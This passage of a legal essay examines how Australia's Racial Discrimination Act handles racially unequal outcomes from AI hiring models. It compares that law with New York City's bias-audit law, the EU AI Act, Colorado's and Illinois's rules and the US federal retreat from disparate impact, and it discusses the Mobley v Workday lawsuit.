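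A complainant may still have to pay the respondent's costs if they sue vexatiously or without reasonable cause, or add to those costs by acting unreasonably. A losing complainant may also have to pay if the respondent had neither a significant power advantage over them nor significant resources compared with theirs, but an employer with 10,000 applicants would find that hard to argue.

Even with the change, a complainant who loses has to pay their own costs. In a case about a model, these include fees for a statistician and probably a computer scientist. The fees matter more in a race case because the complainant bears the burden of proof on reasonableness.

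### What the Act doesn't give an auditor

All of this assumes that an audit exists, but the Act does not require anyone to do one or to keep the records that would make one possible. A deployer does not have to tell applicants that a model scored them, and an outside auditor has no right to see the model or its data. No regulator is responsible for choosing the metric or threshold an audit should use.

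In its 2024 submission on AI, the Australian Human Rights Commission argued that people should have a right to meaningful information about substantially automated decisions. It cited the United Nations committee on racial discrimination, which had warned that discrimination resulting from algorithmic profiling can be harder to detect, and so to contest, than discrimination by people. The submission mainly concerned criminal justice, but a rejected job applicant has the same difficulty.

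The Commission can partly make up for this, because since December 2022 it has been able to inquire into systemic discrimination and publish its findings. But it can't begin a court case, so it could publish a damning report about a hiring model and still have to wait for an applicant to sue.

A deployer that commissions an audit may be able to keep it secret. If it asked for the audit mainly to get legal advice, the report is probably privileged, and a complainant can't obtain it even after suing. The underlying scores and outcomes don't become privileged just because a lawyer asked someone to analyse them, so the complainant's expert could repeat the analysis.

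The Act also gives weak protection to an employee who raises the problem. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission, the Act's rule against victimisation covers people who have made or proposed a complaint to the Commission, or taken part in the complaint process. Under the Sex Discrimination Act, asserting a right is enough. An in-house analyst who loses their job after telling a manager that the model disadvantages Aboriginal applicants might have to look to employment or whistleblower law for protection.

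### Reform in Australia

The Commission's main proposal is a positive duty that would require organisations to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate racial discrimination before anyone complains. The Sex Discrimination Act already contains such a duty, as does Victoria's Equal Opportunity Act, which covers race. The Commission recommended one for the Racial Discrimination Act in its National Anti-Racism Framework in 2024, and again to the Senate inquiry in 2026. It also wants the power to assess whether organisations comply, issue compliance notices, accept enforceable undertakings and ask a court for orders.

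This would remove the need for a complainant. If an employer screened 10,000 people with a model and never checked the results by race, the Commission could ask why. A small business that used the same software to fill one job might reasonably do much less. The duty would not specify which ratio to calculate, so the Commission would need to publish guidance. The duty also would not settle whether a cut-off is reasonable under section 9(1A).

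The Commission's 2021 proposal to presume organisations responsible for their automated decisions would address a different problem, the doubt about whether software can make a decision at all. It would help a complainant who already has evidence, but it would not require anyone to gather that evidence.

In September 2024 the federal government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Organisations would have had to test their systems, keep records for outside assessment, tell people about AI-enabled decisions and let them challenge the results. These general duties would have filled several of the gaps above. The National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied mainly on existing laws, with support from a new AI Safety Institute.

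Parliament amended the Privacy Act in 2024 to require organisations to disclose automated decisions from 10 December 2026. The requirement applies when an organisation covered by the Act uses personal information in a computer program that makes a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of information used and the kinds of decisions involved.

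A rejected applicant will be able to read in an employer's privacy policy that it uses software to rank candidates. The employer doesn't have to tell them whether the software scored their own application, what they scored or why, and it doesn't have to compare results across racial groups. Businesses below the Privacy Act's turnover threshold are mostly exempt. The disclosure is a small step, but it could give a union or a community legal centre a reason to ask questions.

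### New York City makes employers publish the ratio

Unlike the Act, New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city's rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by the highest one. For tools that only give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group scoring above the median. Auditors can't fill in missing race data by guessing from names.

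Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaching it. But a rejected candidate might use the figure in a case under another law, which gives employers a good reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them. They can often do so, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the employer is the first to assess whether its tool does.

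For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used a tool the law covers. Neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell from outside whether an employer had complied.

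In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years. The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and staff directed only three correctly. These figures come from *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide on a technology vendor's blog. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that officials with little technical knowledge did not consistently consult the city's technology office.

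The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

An Australian legislature could learn from the two complaints that a duty to publish audits does little if officials wait for applicants to report breaches they can't see. A public register of covered tools, which every deployer had to join, would at least show who claimed to be exempt. But New York does provide a standard calculation, and a similar one in Australia would spare complainants from arguing about which ratio to use.

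### The European Union makes vendors examine their data

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts most of its duties on the provider, which is usually the vendor. It classifies many hiring, credit-scoring and public-benefit systems as high-risk. Under article 10, the provider of such a system must examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The provider must also document the system and ensure it is assessed against the rules, and for hiring systems it does this assessment itself.

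Article 10 also lets providers who follow safeguards use sensitive data, including racial origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. An Australian vendor has no equivalent permission and would usually need people's consent. Deployers in Europe have their own duties, such as keeping logs for at least six months and telling people that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them.

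The AI Act doesn't define how large an imbalance counts as bias. Examining the data also doesn't measure what happened to real applicants. Even if a vendor uses well-balanced data and documents everything, an employer could choose a cut-off that excludes most of a racial group. Someone excluded this way would rely on separate European equality law, which requires the employer to justify the practice.

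These duties were originally due to apply to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026, which is too short to show whether article 10 makes hiring models fairer.

### Colorado replaces its duty to prevent discrimination

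Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of AI to take steps against "algorithmic discrimination", but it never took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to giving notice.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education. Vendors must give deployers a description of the system's training data, intended uses and known limitations. Vendors and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. These records may include version numbers and change logs, which an auditor needs to reconstruct an old decision.

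An applicant who scored 68 in the hiring example would benefit more from this law than from New York's. The employer would have to give notice before using the model. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the employer would have to explain the model's role in plain language and describe how to find out its name, version, vendor and data sources. The applicant could correct factual errors and request a review of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person with power to change it. The applicant couldn't demand a correction of the score itself.

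That would help find a complainant, whom Australian auditors may lack. It wouldn't supply the comparison between groups, because the law doesn't require a bias audit. People can't sue over a missing notice, because only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

Colorado's existing discrimination law still applies, and the new law makes the existing one easier to use against a vendor. A court must divide fault between the vendor and the deployer according to what each did. If the deployer used the system as the vendor intended, neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own part in the discrimination. Australian law has no such rule for AI, so a vendor's responsibility depends on the general provisions about helpers and agents.

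It's uncertain how soon anyone will enforce the Colorado law. The attorney general's rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the state held a public hearing. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that businesses would get the final rules too late to prepare. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw wanted a binding grace period because such a promise can change.

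A court order has also paused enforcement. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law, and LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June that the pause covers the law's replacement too. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request that xAI will make once the rules are final. The replacement could therefore take effect on 1 January before anyone can enforce it.

California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they apply to larger businesses whose systems make important decisions without real human involvement. These businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. One exception covers hiring tools that assess only whether someone can do the job, provided the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business that relies on this exception would be wise to test its tool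 by race, because it may have to show that the tool meets this condition.

Illinois has the rule most like section 9(1A). Since January 2026, the state's human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, as the Washington Legal Foundation explains. Employers must also tell employees about the AI, and they can't use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. As of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on this notice.

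| Law | Who must act | What they must measure or document | Is an unequal result unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Act | Nobody, until someone complains | Nothing | If the requirement is unreasonable and the other elements are present |
| New York City | Employers | Yearly impact ratios by sex and race | Not under this law |
| EU AI Act | Mainly vendors | Possible biases in data, and how the vendor dealt with them | Not by itself |
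| Colorado | Vendors and deployers | Data, limitations, versions and notices | Not under this law, but state discrimination law applies |
| Illinois | Employers | Nothing numerical, but they must give notice | If it has the effect of discriminating |

The Act has two advantages over the New York, EU and Colorado rules. It prohibits an unreasonable requirement even if the deployer has completed all its paperwork, and it doesn't depend on a definition of AI. An employer can't avoid section 9(1A) by arguing that its tool is a spreadsheet or that a recruiter looked at the score. The employer can also be liable to the people it harmed, who don't have to wait for an official to act.

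### The American retreat from disparate impact

While some US states were adding duties, the federal government was abandoning disparate impact, the American equivalent of indirect discrimination. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it as far as the law allowed. The employment regulator had already deleted its guidance on testing hiring software for unequal effects, guidance it had earlier cited in support of a job applicant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

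The regulator told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department's lawyers continued the same policy in their June 2026 opinion on the employment guidelines, and the regulator continued it by planning to withdraw parts of those guidelines.

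None of this repealed the 1991 statute on disparate impact, so workers can still sue, but they are less likely to have a federal agency's support. *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, predicted fewer federal cases and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs. The federal government has also pressured the states. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a July proposal that cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

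In his order, the president objected that disparate impact comes close to presuming discrimination from unequal results. He also objected that employers protect themselves by hiring according to race, an argument the Justice Department repeated in 2026. Justice Antonin Scalia had made a similar argument in a 2009 case about firefighters' promotion exams. He reasoned that if employers must look at a test's results by race and change the test when those results are bad, the law is pushing them to make decisions because of race.

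Defenders of liability for unintentional discrimination cite *Griggs v Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court said that good intentions don't excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability. People without the diploma the company required were already doing the jobs well. The same reasoning applies to software, because if only deliberate discrimination counted, an employer could avoid liability by not checking what its model does.

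A fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule does tempt employers to adjust their numbers, as its opponents argue. But this objection is much weaker against section 9(1A), which has no threshold and leaves the complainant to prove that the requirement was unreasonable. If anything, the Australian rule puts too little pressure on employers.

### Mobley v Workday

The most important American test of these ideas is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

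In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She allowed them on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, a law firm's blog. Section 18A of the Australian Act would not by itself support such a claim, because it makes the employer liable, not the agent.

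In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged 40 and over who had been denied a recommendation since September 2020. Workday objected that employers used its software in different ways. Lin thought the central issue was whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants, and that this was "susceptible to common proof", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The pymetrics study is a reason for caution, because one vendor's models had an adverse impact for some positions but not for most others. Workday can ask the court to reconsider the group after the parties have exchanged evidence.

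In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, and cited two appeal courts that had agreed. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026), the charitable arm of AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, asked to argue the opposite. The trade publication HR Dive reported that Lin refused to dismiss the claims. None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anybody.

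The group that Lin approved covers only age claims. Mobley's race claim is still an individual one, so the case may be less useful for understanding racial discrimination than its fame suggests. Older applicants also have to hear about Mobley's case and opt in, whereas an Australian class action includes everyone who fits the group's description unless they opt out. All 760 rejected applicants in the hiring example could be part of an Australian case without knowing that a model had scored them, as long as somebody first made a representative complaint to the Commission.
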